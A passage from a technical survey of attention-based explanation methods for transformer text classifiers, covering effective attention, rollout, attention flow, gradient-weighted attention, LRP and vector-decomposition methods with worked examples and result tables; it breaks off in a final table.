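Naim and Asher's efficient attention, described earlier, is a variant whose weights do add up to 1. The two can give very different results. Suppose the vectors are one-dimensional, with values 0 for [SEP], 2 for "dull" and 1 for "film". All three columns of weights below give an output of 0.35.

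| Token | Value | Original weight | Effective attention | Efficient attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.66 |
| dull | 2 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| film | 1 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Effective attention removes the weight on [SEP], which had no effect on the output. Efficient attention keeps most of that weight because its weights have to add up to 1, and it ranks "film" far above "dull". This example supports Brunner and colleagues, who considered a version whose weights add up to 1 and found its interpretation unclear.

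The example also shows a weakness of effective attention. With one dimension, "dull" always gets twice as much effective attention as "film", whatever the original weights were, because the remainder depends only on the values and the output. With the 64 dimensions of a real head, effective attention keeps more of the original pattern, but less of it in longer texts. On Wikipedia texts of up to 128 tokens, its correlation with the original weights fell as length increased.

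In the same data, effective attention no longer had the peak at [SEP] in the middle layers or the sharp peak at punctuation in the last few layers, which agrees with the no-op explanation. However, effective attention doesn't solve the problem of sinks for short texts, here those of up to 64 tokens, because it is then normally identical to the original weights, as efficient attention is. A [SEP] with a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1 keeps its 0.8 even though the vector is almost zero, because effective attention removes only what cancels exactly. Kobayashi and colleagues' lengths don't have this limitation.

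### Which alternatives a head can produce

In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj and colleagues reply that alternative weights count only if the head could compute them from its queries and keys.

Before the softmax, the attention scores for a text form a table that is the product of the queries and the keys. If each key has 64 numbers, the table has a rank of at most 64, so every row is a combination of the same 64 or fewer rows. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether alternative weights satisfy this limit. They trained a one-layer transformer on IMDB, took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, and constructed 1,000 random alternative tables of weights with the same output for each review. Every alternative required scores with a rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

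This shows that typical alternatives are unreachable, but not that all are. Tables with such a low rank are so rare that random sampling would be very unlikely to find one even if many existed. The paper still describes the weights as prone to being non-unique.

Counting the conditions for a single row strengthens the reply. If the keys and value vectors stay fixed, the head can change a row only by changing its query, which has 64 numbers. Keeping the output fixed imposes 64 conditions, which generally leaves no room for gradual changes. So although the output leaves 63 dimensions free, the head cannot use most of that freedom.

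Bhardwaj and colleagues also propose two ways to make the weights more identifiable. One is to use shorter keys, which restricts the possible scores further. The other is to make the value vectors as long as the embeddings (512 numbers in their models) and add the heads' outputs instead of joining them. This made the weights unique for IMDB reviews of up to about 380 tokens. Neither change reduced accuracy. On IMDB, accuracy was 80.3% for the ordinary design with keys of 64 numbers, 88.4% with keys of a single number, and 87.7% with long value vectors and keys of 64 numbers. These were one-layer models trained from scratch, so the results may not carry over to BERT.

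The weights wouldn't be a good explanation even if no other weights gave the same output. In the example with "dull" and [SEP], [SEP] would still have the darkest shade while adding a shorter vector than "dull".

### Why length is only a proxy

Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector corrects that error, but length ignores direction. The lengths of the weighted vectors set an upper limit on the length of the output:

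‖Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)‖ ≤ Σ_j α_ij ‖f(x_j)‖

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses this inequality to explain why a head that attends mainly to short vectors has almost no effect. The inequality doesn't guarantee that a head attending to long vectors has a large effect, since those vectors can cancel each other out. Suppose a head gives "brilliant" and "dull" a weight of 0.5 each, and their vectors are (2, 1) and (−2, 1). Each weighted vector has a length of about 1.12, but they add up to (0, 1) because their first coordinates cancel.

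Cunningham and Muça Cirone take direction into account by measuring how far each weighted vector points the same way as the output o_i of the whole attention layer:

c_ij = α_ij · (‖f(x_j)‖ / ‖o_i‖) · cos(o_i, f(x_j))

Added up over all tokens and heads, these contribution weights equal 1, and a token that pulls against the output gets a negative one. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token has an average attention weight of 0.71 but a contribution of only 0.14. (The paper gives exactly the same figures for the 3B model, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.)

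For the other tokens in the 8B model, attention weights alone explain 45% of the variance in the contributions. Multiplying the weights by length raises this to 58%, and multiplying them by the cosine instead raises it to 83%, so direction accounts for more of what the weights leave out than length does. These percentages don't show that the contributions are faithful, because contributions are by definition the product of weight, length and cosine.

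A removal test is more informative about faithfulness. Cunningham and Muça Cirone ran one on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked the tokens other than sinks by each measure, then set the vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer. Contribution weights best identified the tokens the models needed for predicting text, followed by the measures that include length, and then by attention weights alone. Including length therefore improves on attention weights alone, though the test concerns language modelling and not classification.

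For a classifier, the direction of the layer's output may not be the one that matters. In the example with "brilliant" and "dull", each word has a contribution weight of 0.5. If the logit depends on the first coordinate, however, "brilliant" adds 1 to it and "dull" subtracts 1, and neither their lengths nor their contribution weights show this opposition. If it depends on the second coordinate, both words push the same way. With g now standing for the gradient of the logit with respect to the head's output, a token's direct contribution to the logit is approximately

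α_ij g · f(x_j)

The direct contribution through this head can't exceed the length of the gradient g times the length of the weighted vector, so a very short weighted vector can't contribute much. A long one may still contribute nothing, for instance if it carries only grammatical information that the classifier doesn't use. Some methods follow the value vectors through the whole model because g depends on all the later layers and differs from text to text.

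## Combining heads and layers using attention weights alone

BERT-base produces 144 tables of attention weights for every text, but a heatmap shows only one number per token. Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, collected existing ways to reduce the tables to token scores and added some new ones. One can average the heads in a layer, multiply them or select one, and then do the same with the layers. The token scores can then be taken from the resulting table as the attention from [CLS] to each token, the attention from each token to [CLS], or the mean or maximum of each column. With H heads per layer and M layers, there are (2 + H) × (2 + M) × 4 possible combinations, or 784 for BERT-base.

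Some of these make little sense for a classifier that uses only the final vector at [CLS]. In the last layer, the rows for all other positions produce vectors that the classifier never uses. The column means of that layer's table therefore consist almost entirely of weights that can't affect the prediction.

Mylonas and colleagues found no combination that was reliably best, so they use a removal test to choose one for each text. The test deletes each token in turn and divides the change in the predicted probability by the token's rank in the explanation. These deletions already give the leave-one-out scores, which get the highest possible result on the test. The method is therefore in effect a search for the combination that comes closest to scores already computed.

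### Mean or maximum over the heads

Suppose four heads give token a weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and every head gives token b a weight of 0.3. Averaging across heads ranks b first, with 0.30 against 0.25, while taking the maximum ranks a first, with 0.7 against 0.3.

The mean is reasonable if all heads matter equally, and the maximum if one specialised head determines the label, but the weights don't show which is true. Lopardo and colleagues point out that heads often concentrate on different parts of a document, so the two scores can give very different explanations. The maximum also depends on a single extreme head, and a head whose function doesn't apply to the text may put nearly all its weight on [SEP].

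### Attention rollout

Combining layers is harder, because from the second layer on, the weights apply to vectors that already mix information from several words. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) found that the weights in a six-layer transformer were almost uniform above the third layer, perhaps because this mixing had left all positions with similar information.

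Their attention rollout traces the weights back to the input tokens. For each layer, they average the heads to get one table W and then mix it with the identity matrix I, which has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

The identity matrix represents the residual connection, which passes each position's vector on unchanged. Multiplying the tables from the last layer down to the first gives the rollout table, whose [CLS] row contains the heatmap scores.

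Take a model with two layers and the tokens [CLS], "good" and "film", in that order. In layer 1, the row of W for [CLS] is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and the rows for "good" and "film" are both (0, 1, 0). The position of "film" thus takes all its new content from "good". Mixing in the identity gives these rows of A:

- [CLS]: (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)
- good: (0, 1, 0)
- film: (0, 0.5, 0.5)

In layer 2, the [CLS] row of W is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), which becomes (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The rollout scores are then

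good: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.37

film: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.21

The remaining 0.42 goes to [CLS] itself. The last layer's weights are 0.6 for "film" and 0.2 for "good", but rollout gives "good" more weight than "film". This is because half of the vector at "film" came from "good", and [CLS] had already received more from "good" than from "film" in layer 1.

The result depends on the equal split between attention and the residual connection, which is an assumption rather than a measurement of the model. With A = 0.1W + 0.9I, "film" would have the slightly higher score, 0.072 to 0.063.

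### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats the entries of A as the capacities of pipes. A token's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and [CLS] in the last layer, given that whatever flows into any position in between must flow out.

Rollout multiplies the weights along a path, whereas a path in a flow network can carry as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the three paths from [CLS] to each word don't share any pipes, so their capacities simply add up:

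good: min(0.6, 0.2) + min(0.1, 1) + min(0.3, 0.5) = 0.6

film: min(0.6, 0.1) + min(0.1, 0) + min(0.3, 0.5) = 0.4

The next table compares the scores for this text.

| Score | [CLS] | good | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 weights | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Layer 2 weights | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Mean of the two layers | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Rollout | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Flow | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

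The flow scores add up to 1.6, and so are not shares of a total, because Abnar and Zuidema compute each token's flow separately, as if no other token used the network's capacity. A token's flow score is never below its rollout score, since the amounts in rollout also stay within the capacities. Abnar and Zuidema found that the most attended tokens differ less in their flow scores than in their rollout scores.

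In a deeper model, many paths share connections, so flow needs a maximum-flow algorithm. For d layers and n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give a running time on the order of d·n² for rollout and d²·n⁴ for flow. By these formulas, an average IMDB review takes about 90 times as long as an average SST sentence with rollout, and nearly 8,000 times as long with flow. In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) took 1.4 to 2.1 seconds on a personal computer to compute flow for one short sentence in GPT-2. They suggest merging layers or neighbouring tokens when the computation takes too long.

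### Flow and Shapley values

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, offered a theoretical reason to prefer flow. They treat the tokens as players and the total flow as the payoff, so a token's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the total flow. They argue that this value equals the amount flowing through the token, as long as all the players are in the same layer, because blocking one token then doesn't affect the flow through the others.

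Metzger and colleagues show that this last step is wrong. Suppose a position gives two tokens a weight of 0.5 each, but receives a weight of only 0.5 from the next layer. Either token alone can use the full 0.5, and the two together can't use more, so what one token adds depends on whether the other is already included.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, found another problem with Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's method, which computes one maximum flow for all tokens at once. This flow is often not unique. In the example with "good" and "film", the total flow is 1. One maximum flow sends 0.6 of it to "good" and nothing to "film", while another sends 0.1 to "good" and 0.4 to "film". Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a term to the optimisation so that it has only one solution.

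Both papers then restore the link to Shapley values by defining the payoff of a group of tokens as the sum of their individual flows. Metzger and colleagues call the proof trivial. Any numbers are Shapley values if the payoff is defined as their sum, including raw attention weights, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say can't be Shapley values.

The payoff also has little to do with the prediction. Each row of A adds up to 1, so the total flow from [CLS] to the input tokens is always 1, however confident the classifier is. This contradicts Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's claim that the total flow reflects the model's confidence. The Shapley property is therefore not evidence that flow is faithful to the classifier's output.

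### Agreement with other importance scores

Abnar and Zuidema's main test uses a task where the relevant word is known. Their model reads the part of a sentence before the verb, such as "the key to the cabinets", and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. The answer depends on "key". The model has six layers with eight heads each and is right 96% of the time.

For comparison, they computed blank-out scores, a variant of leave-one-out scores in which an unknown-word token replaces each token in turn. The table gives the mean Spearman correlation between these scores and the [CLS] row over 2,000 sentences. For rollout and flow, the column for each layer uses that layer and all earlier ones.

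| Score | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, the correlation rises from 0.29 with raw attention to 0.71 with rollout. The correlation with gradient scores rises from 0.46 with raw attention to 0.54 with rollout and 0.61 with flow. Tracing the weights back to the input clearly works better than reading them off the last layer.

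On this task, though, the raw weights of the first layer do about as well as rollout, with 0.69 for blank-out scores and 0.53 for gradients.

The first column also shows how much a special token can affect these averages. In layer 1, rollout differs from raw attention only by the added identity matrix. In the [CLS] row, this halves every word's weight and raises the weight of [CLS], so the words stay in the same order. The drop from 0.69 to 0.32 must come from [CLS] moving up the ranking. Some of the other differences in the table may also come more from [CLS] than from the words.

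The three methods hardly differ on sentiment. For a DistilBERT model fine-tuned on SST, the last-layer correlations with gradient scores were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The standard deviations were about 0.2 over only 100 sentences, so even the ranking is uncertain. In the verb task, a single word usually decides the answer, which may make the task unusually easy for a method based on attention.

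Flow can miss the token that decides a prediction, as an example from Metzger and colleagues shows. They used a sentiment model based on RoBERTa, a BERT-type model pre-trained on more data. The model gave "John is a good killer" a 0.01 probability of being positive. Adding a smiling emoji raised this to 0.59 and changed the label to positive. "Killer" had the highest flow of any ordinary token in both versions, and the emoji's flow was low. Some individual heads had a flow of 1.0 to the emoji, but averaging over the heads hid this.

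### Masking tests and expert annotations

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht masked the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the tokens in each text, and averaged the drop in the predicted label's probability. A larger drop means the method found tokens that affected the prediction more. The table gives their results for the methods that use only attention weights, with Integrated Gradients for comparison.

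| Dataset | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| IMDB | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Yelp | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Amazon | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| AG News | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets, and flow did better on the same four. Rollout's advantage in the verb task therefore doesn't carry over to ordinary text classification. The weights still have some use, since the drop was only 0.18 for raw attention and 0.22 for rollout when the researchers masked the *lowest*-ranked tokens on SST instead.

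Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, compared the scores with human judgement. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to recognise biased sentences from the news, in which experts had marked the biased words. They measured the probability that a marked token scores higher than an unmarked one, so random scores would give 0.5. Across four models, the last layer's [CLS] weights scored 0.47 to 0.55 and rollout scored 0.43 to 0.52.

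This tests plausibility. The models classified more than four fifths of the sentences correctly, but they may have relied on words that the experts didn't mark. The rollout figures also need caution, because the paper's formula multiplies the layers' attention matrices from first to last. That order traces the wrong paths when [CLS] is the row, though the code may use a different order.

### What happens to rollout as models get deeper

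Rollout can also be interpreted as a random walk, which makes its behaviour in deep models easier to see. The walk starts at [CLS] in the last layer and goes down one layer at a time. At each layer it stays at its position with probability 0.5, and otherwise jumps to a position chosen according to the attention weights. A token's rollout score is the probability that the walk ends at that token.

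Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, group the possible paths by how many times they pass through attention instead of the residual connection. A model with 12 layers has 2¹² = 4,096 such paths, and only 12 of them pass through attention exactly once. Those 12 paths, which link [CLS] directly to the words it attends to, contribute only 0.3% of the rollout. Most of the rollout comes from longer chains of attention, and the average path has six attention steps.

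When attention is chained through many layers, the result tends to depend little on the starting position. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, the largest total variation distance between any two rows of the rollout table. When the coefficient is close to 0, every position has nearly the same row. They trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements, and averaged the rollout tables over the test set.

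| Layers | Largest distance between rows |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.012 |
| 11 | 0.00076 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 |

Accuracy was about the same at every depth. The distance fell by about half with each additional layer. It would fall by exactly half if all positions in a layer distributed their attention identically, because the rows of A would then differ only in the half that comes from the identity matrix.

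When the [CLS] row is the same as every other row, it shows where attention ends up from any starting point, not what [CLS] in particular collected. In these models that common row wasn't uniform, and it differed from the one in untrained models, so training does affect it. Its top six measurements overlapped by 50% to 78% with those from a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values, but the rank correlation over all 72 measurements was close to zero. Biccari and colleagues present rollout as a description of how attention spreads, not as an explanation of the prediction.

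The models discussed above don't process text, but Liang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in language models. In both BERT-type and newer models, rollout looked much the same for different texts and put nearly all the weight on a few unimportant tokens. The researchers attribute this to attention sinks.

The random walk shows how a sink can accumulate most of the rollout weight. To simplify Clark and colleagues' findings about layers 6 to 10 of BERT, suppose that in those five layers every token except [SEP] puts exactly half its attention on [SEP], and [SEP] attends only to itself. A walk at any other token then moves to [SEP] with probability 0.25 in each layer, and stays there. After the five layers, 76% of the rollout weight is on [SEP], even though [SEP] adds little to the output.

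Liang and colleagues also measured how much information about the individual text remains in the combined maps. They trained an image classifier to recognise which text an attention map came from, using maps from several language models, and then tested it on maps from a model it hadn't seen. When that model was Qwen2-1.5B, the classifier recognised the text from 27.9% of the rollout maps and from 52.6% of the maps made by averaging the attention tables over all layers. The figures also depend on how similar the models' maps are, but they suggest that multiplying many layers together removes information that averaging keeps.

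Models that generate text have an additional bias toward early tokens, which can receive attention from more positions than later ones. Abnar and Zuidema warn that both of their methods will favour these tokens without a correction. Metzger and colleagues included a correction but still found that the first token contributed most in GPT-2 and in DialogPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations. They suggest that the many short comments on Reddit may explain this result in DialogPT. Since GPT-2 has the same bias, an attention sink is a more likely explanation.

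### Mean, maximum and rollout in the same language models

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of combining the weights in recent language models as part of *Surrogate Fidelity*, a study of whether an open model can explain the behaviour of a closed one. They gave several Qwen 2.5 and Llama models yes-or-no questions about short passages, and scored each sentence of the prompt by the attention it received from the final position, where the model gives its answer.

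The three scores are the mean over all heads and layers, the maximum, and rollout. The squared correlation between mean and maximum was 0.67 to 0.96, depending on the model, but rollout's squared correlation with either was at most 0.054. A reader who sees a heatmap labelled only "attention" therefore can't know even roughly how it would look with another method of combining the weights.

Mean attention, maximum attention and rollout all failed to predict the effect of deleting a sentence. The researchers measured how each deletion changed one model's log-odds of "true" against "false", and compared that change with attention in another model. Among the open models, the median squared correlation was 0.005 for the mean and 0.003 each for the maximum and rollout. The effects of the same deletions in another open model were a far better predictor, with a median of 0.40.

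Part of this failure is inevitable, because deleting a sentence can move the answer towards "true" or towards "false", while attention weights are never negative. Even a score that perfectly matched the size of every effect could have a correlation near zero with the signed effects. The result is strong evidence against reading attention as support for an answer, but weaker evidence against reading it as a measure of how much a sentence affects the answer in either direction.

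The models' attention patterns were nevertheless very similar. The median squared correlation between two open models was 0.90 for mean attention but 0.40 for the effects of deletion, so two models can attend to the same sentences and still depend on them in different ways.

### Class, sign, value vectors and feed-forward layers

A score made only from attention weights cannot show which class a word supports, or whether the word counts for or against the predicted class. Swapping the two rows of BERT's output layer would reverse the positive or negative label of every review, but all 144 tables of weights would stay the same because the model computes them before the output layer. Mean, maximum, rollout and flow would therefore give the same heatmap for opposite labels. Class-specific variants get the missing class information from gradients.

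The same argument applies to everything else that comes after the last set of attention weights. Changing the value vectors or the feed-forward network in the last layer could reverse any prediction without changing any attention weight. In earlier layers, both can influence later weights, but rollout and flow still count a weight of 0.3 the same whether the value vector is very short or long.

The feed-forward networks are a separate problem because they can change what a vector means without moving information between positions. Suppose the vector at "good" has picked up information from "not", and a feed-forward network turns the combination into a signal for a negative review. Rollout would still divide the credit between "not" and "good" according to the attention weights, as if the network had not changed the vector.

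## Adding gradients, value vectors or learned coefficients to attention

Several methods multiply the attention weights by a factor that adds some of the information the weights leave out. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) classifies common methods by this factor, which can be the gradient of the weight, the length of the transformed vector or a relevance score. Other methods learn from data how much each head should count.

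### Weighting each head by the gradient

In a classifier with one attention layer, multiplying each weight by its gradient gives α_t s_t, position t's contribution to the logit. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, apply the same product to every head of a transformer. Later comparisons call their method GAE. For a text classifier, it has four steps:

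1. Choose a class and compute the gradient of its score with respect to every attention weight.
2. Multiply each weight by its gradient, and replace negative products with zero.
3. Average the resulting tables over the heads in each layer, and add the identity matrix for the residual connection.
4. Multiply the layers' tables together, as in rollout, and take the [CLS] row as the token scores.

In the review "plot thin acting superb", the products for the positive class are 0, −1.0, 0.1 and 1.2. Step 2 leaves 0.1 for "acting" and 1.2 for "superb". The signs are all reversed for the negative class, so step 2 leaves only "thin", with 1.0. The two classes therefore have different heatmaps, whereas the weights alone would give them the same one.

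Chefer and colleagues criticise rollout for adding up contributions that should have cancelled out, but their own method, GAE, can do the same because it replaces negative products with zero. Suppose a token contributes −0.8 through one head and 0.8 through another. Its average contribution is 0, but GAE gives it 0.4 because it sets the −0.8 to zero before averaging.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) describes an earlier version of the method, which multiplies the gradient by a relevance score for each attention weight instead of by the weight itself. Chefer and colleagues tested it on a BERT model that classifies film reviews. They compared the 10 to 80 highest-scoring tokens with the passages that people had marked as reasons for the label. At every number of tokens, the method matched these passages better than raw attention and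 rollout did. This is evidence that its explanations are plausible to people, but not that they are faithful to the model.

In *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, Eggen and colleagues isolate the effect of the gradient in text classification. They averaged the attention weights from [CLS] over all heads and layers of fine-tuned BERT models, with and without multiplying them by the positive gradients. They then masked the highest-scoring tokens and measured the average drop in the model's output for the class.

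| Score | SST | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention from [CLS] | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Attention from [CLS] × gradient | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| Attention from all positions × gradient | 0.152 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Weighting [CLS] attention by the gradient increases the drop by 66% to 77%. The choice of attention rows matters about as much. When the gradient-weighted scores include the rows of all positions, they are no better than plain [CLS] attention on IMDB and AG News.

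### Attention-based Shapley values

Eggen and colleagues present the [CLS] scores as Shapley values of a game in which a group's payoff is the sum of its members' scores. As with attention flow, each token's Shapley value is therefore the score it already had, which they acknowledge.

Two other games use the attention weights between ordinary tokens, and in both, a group's payoff is a sum over pairs of its members. For each pair, one game adds the weights in both directions, while the other takes only the larger weight. Eggen and colleagues think the second game's Shapley values have no simple formula because taking a maximum is nonlinear, so for longer texts they estimate these values from 100 sampled groups.

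The larger of two fixed numbers is also fixed, so each token's value can be computed exactly, without sampling. It is half the sum over the token's pairs, apart from a small correction for groups with one member. The estimate from random groups was poor on IMDB, with a drop of 0.059 compared with 0.039 for random scores, so the unnecessary sampling may have made the method look worse than it is.

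Eggen and colleagues also add attention to a method that measures how strongly a concept, such as "striped", affects a class. The original method finds a direction in the model's vectors that represents the concept, then measures how the class score changes along it. They measure this change for each token and weight it by the attention from [CLS]. They tested their version only on images, and they say neither version can be said to give the true sensitivity to a concept.

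### Dividing the class score backward through the model

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score of a class and divides it among the units in the layer below, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input tokens. If input i adds x_i w_ij to unit j in a linear layer, its relevance is

R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / Σ_k x_k w_kj) R_j

Suppose a unit has a relevance of 6, and its two inputs contributed 4 and −1 to its value of 3. The inputs then receive 4/3 and −1/3 of the relevance, or 8 and −2, which add up to 6. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer because the fractions for each unit add up to 1.

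Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show that gradient times input breaks this rule in two parts of a transformer. One is the attention head, where the inputs also determine the weights. The other is layer normalisation, which subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Scaling the vector up by 1% hardly changes the normalised result, so the gradient in the vector's direction is almost zero. Gradient times input therefore loses nearly all the relevance at this step.

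To fix this, they treat the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants when computing the gradient. In the four-word review, ordinary gradient times input gives "thin" a score of −2.85 and "superb" a score of 2.42. With constant weights, the scores are −1.0 and 1.2, which are the words' actual contributions to the logit.

Ali and colleagues tested the scores by replacing every token in a text with an unknown token, then restoring the original tokens from the highest score to the lowest. The table gives the area under the curve of the correct label's probability as tokens are restored, so higher is better.

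| Score | IMDB | SST | Tweets: sentiment | Tweets: hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.484 | 0.640 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.708 | 0.712 | 0.515 | 0.663 |
| Rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 0.520 | 0.659 |
| GAE | 0.872 | 0.821 | 0.611 | 0.762 |
| Gradient × input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.651 | 0.772 |
| Same, constant attention weights | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.668 | 0.797 |
| Same, constant standard deviation | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.710 | 0.829 |
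| Same, both constant | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.713 | 0.838 |

GAE clearly improves on attention weights alone, partly because it takes the class into account. Attention alone may restore words that oppose the label as early as words that support it. Ordinary gradient times input does better than GAE on five of the seven text datasets in the study, although it doesn't use an attention heatmap. Most of the further improvement comes from the rule for layer normalisation, not the rule for attention.

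Ali and colleagues also removed the tokens with the smallest absolute scores first and measured how far the output moved. On IMDB, this error was 0.65 for their own method, 1.04 for rollout, 1.63 for GAE and 1.65 for last-layer attention. GAE probably does badly because it gives a score of zero to words that oppose the label, so the test removes them early even though they affect the output.

According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), this early form of LRP has no relevance rule for the activation functions in the feed-forward networks. AttnLRP, a later form proposed by Achtibat and colleagues in 2024, also handles attention differently. Where the model multiplies an attention weight by a value, AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each. The half given to the weight then passes through the softmax to the queries and keys, so a word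 can get credit for changing where the model attends.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the relevances produced by the equal split depend on the order of multiplication. If a model computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by first multiplying 2 by 3, the three numbers receive relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Both orders compute the same function, and setting any of the three numbers to zero lowers the result by 24. In a small image model without a softmax, AttnLRP's scores for the two orders of multiplication had a correlation of only 0.79.

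### Following each token's share forward

Another approach is to split the vector at each position into shares from the input tokens and follow these shares through the layers. Kobayashi and colleagues, who had measured the weighted vectors in a single head, added the residual connection and layer normalisation to their analysis in 2021. They found that attention mixes information between positions less than researchers had assumed, because much of each vector comes through the residual connection.

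Let x_i←k be the share of the vector at position i that comes from input token k. At the start, each position's vector comes entirely from its own token. After attention and the residual connection, the share is

x_i←k + Σ_h Σ_j α_ij f(x_j←k)

where h runs over the heads, each with its own weights α and transformation f. If the attention weights are constants and f has no bias term, adding the shares over all tokens gives exactly the vector that the model computed. A bias belongs to no token, so it needs a separate rule. Layer normalisation keeps the sum correct as long as the method subtracts each share's own mean and divides every share by the standard deviation of the *whole* vector.

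Two methods from 2022 reduce the shares to a single number per pair of positions in each layer and combine the layers as rollout does. GlobEnc, by Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, uses the length of each share as this number. It includes both residual connections and both normalisations in a layer, but leaves out the feed-forward network itself. ALTI, by Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, covers the attention block and measures how much closer each share brings the sum to the block's output. Both methods measure how much attention and the residual connection contribute, while rollout assumes they contribute equally.

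The two measures can disagree. Suppose the output (3, 1) is the sum of the shares (4, 0) and (−1, 1). By length, the first share gets 74% of the credit and the second 26%. ALTI measures distance by adding up the absolute differences between coordinates, which puts the output 4 away from zero. Subtracting the first share from the output leaves a distance of 2, so that share scores 4 − 2 = 2. Subtracting the second instead leaves a distance of 4, so it scores zero and the first share gets all the credit.

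In its developers' tests, GlobEnc agreed more closely with gradient-based scores than earlier methods did. Ferrando and colleagues reported that ALTI was more faithful than gradient methods. The GlobEnc result is weaker evidence of faithfulness because it shows only agreement between methods.

DecompX, which Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues published in 2023, keeps the shares as vectors all the way to the classifier's output. This requires a way to split the feed-forward network's activation function φ. If a unit receives u, the sum of the shares u_k, DecompX gives token k

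(φ(u) / u) · u_k

These shares add up to φ(u). For example, a rectifier leaves the sum of 3 and −1 unchanged at 2, so DecompX keeps the shares at 3 and −1. Applying the rectifier to each share separately would give 3 and 0, which add up to 3 instead of 2. The shares at [CLS] then pass through the output layer, which gives each token a positive or negative contribution to the logit of every class. Modarressi and colleagues found that DecompX consistently beat gradient-based and other vector-based methods in standard faithfulness tests on several datasets.

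DecompX and the method of Ali and colleagues both fix the attention weights and standard deviations, which makes the model linear except for its activation functions. In a linear model without biases, following the shares forward, as DecompX does, gives the same contributions as gradient times input. The two methods therefore differ mainly in how they treat activation functions and biases. Following the shares forward also needs much more memory, because each layer has one vector for every pair of position and token, or 16,384 vectors for a text of 128 tokens.

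Shares that add up correctly can still assign credit badly. Suppose "good" contributes 1 to a rectifier unit and "not" contributes −3. The unit outputs 0, so both words get a share of 0, although "not" switched the unit off. Similarly, when attention weights are treated as constants, a word gets no credit for changing where another position attends.

### Learning token importance from people

Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, trains a small network, ExpNet, to turn BERT's attention weights into importance scores, whereas the methods above use fixed formulas. For each token, ExpNet takes 24 inputs from BERT's last layer, which are the weights from [CLS] to the token and from the token to [CLS] in each of the 12 heads. ExpNet has one hidden layer of 16 units, and 417 parameters in total.

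ExpNet learns to identify the words that an annotator marked as the reason for the label. People marked the words in HateXplain, a dataset of hateful and offensive posts. For SST and for CoLA, which contains grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the training texts and people marked the test texts. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two datasets at a time and tested it on the third. The table gives F1 for identifying the marked words.

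| Score | SST | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| GAE | 0.350 | 0.354 | 0.391 |
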